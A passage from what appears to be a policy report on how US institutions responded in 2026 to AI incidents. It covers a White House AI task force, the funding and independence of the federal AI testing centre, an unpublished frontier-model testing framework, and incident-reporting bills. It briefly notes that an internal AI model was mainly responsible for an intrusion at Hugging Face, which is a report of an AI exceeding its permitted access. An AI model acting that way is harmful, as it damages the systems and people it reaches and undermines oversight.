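No government seems to have adopted any of the three proposals as written. The nearest equivalent to Easterly's council is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It began with a 120-day clock and told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Those reports could supply some of what Easterly's council would need. But companies can report only what they have detected, and Anthropic took more than six months to find its January case.

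The closest thing to Zelikow's institution in the United States is the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, known in July as CAISI and by November as CAISSI. CNAS put its budget at roughly $10 million a year, against about $88 million for its British counterpart, and noted that American think tanks had recommended $59 million to $100 million. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Reporting directly to the White House might speed up decisions, but it makes the evaluators less independent, and outsiders cannot check their work without published research.

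The administration also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had not published it by the time CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. It covers models that companies plan to release. In July, CNAS had urged the White House to cover powerful models that companies use only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal model of this kind.

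On June 25, less than four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to make companies report serious AI incidents. In August, Representative Lieu's office published an article saying that none of the bills on AI and national security had yet produced real accountability, although California, New York and Illinois had passed their own laws.

No government is publicly known to have appointed a policy devil's advocate for AI. The United States closed the Strategic Futures Group nine months before Langan Riekhof and Lin suggested appointing such an advocate.
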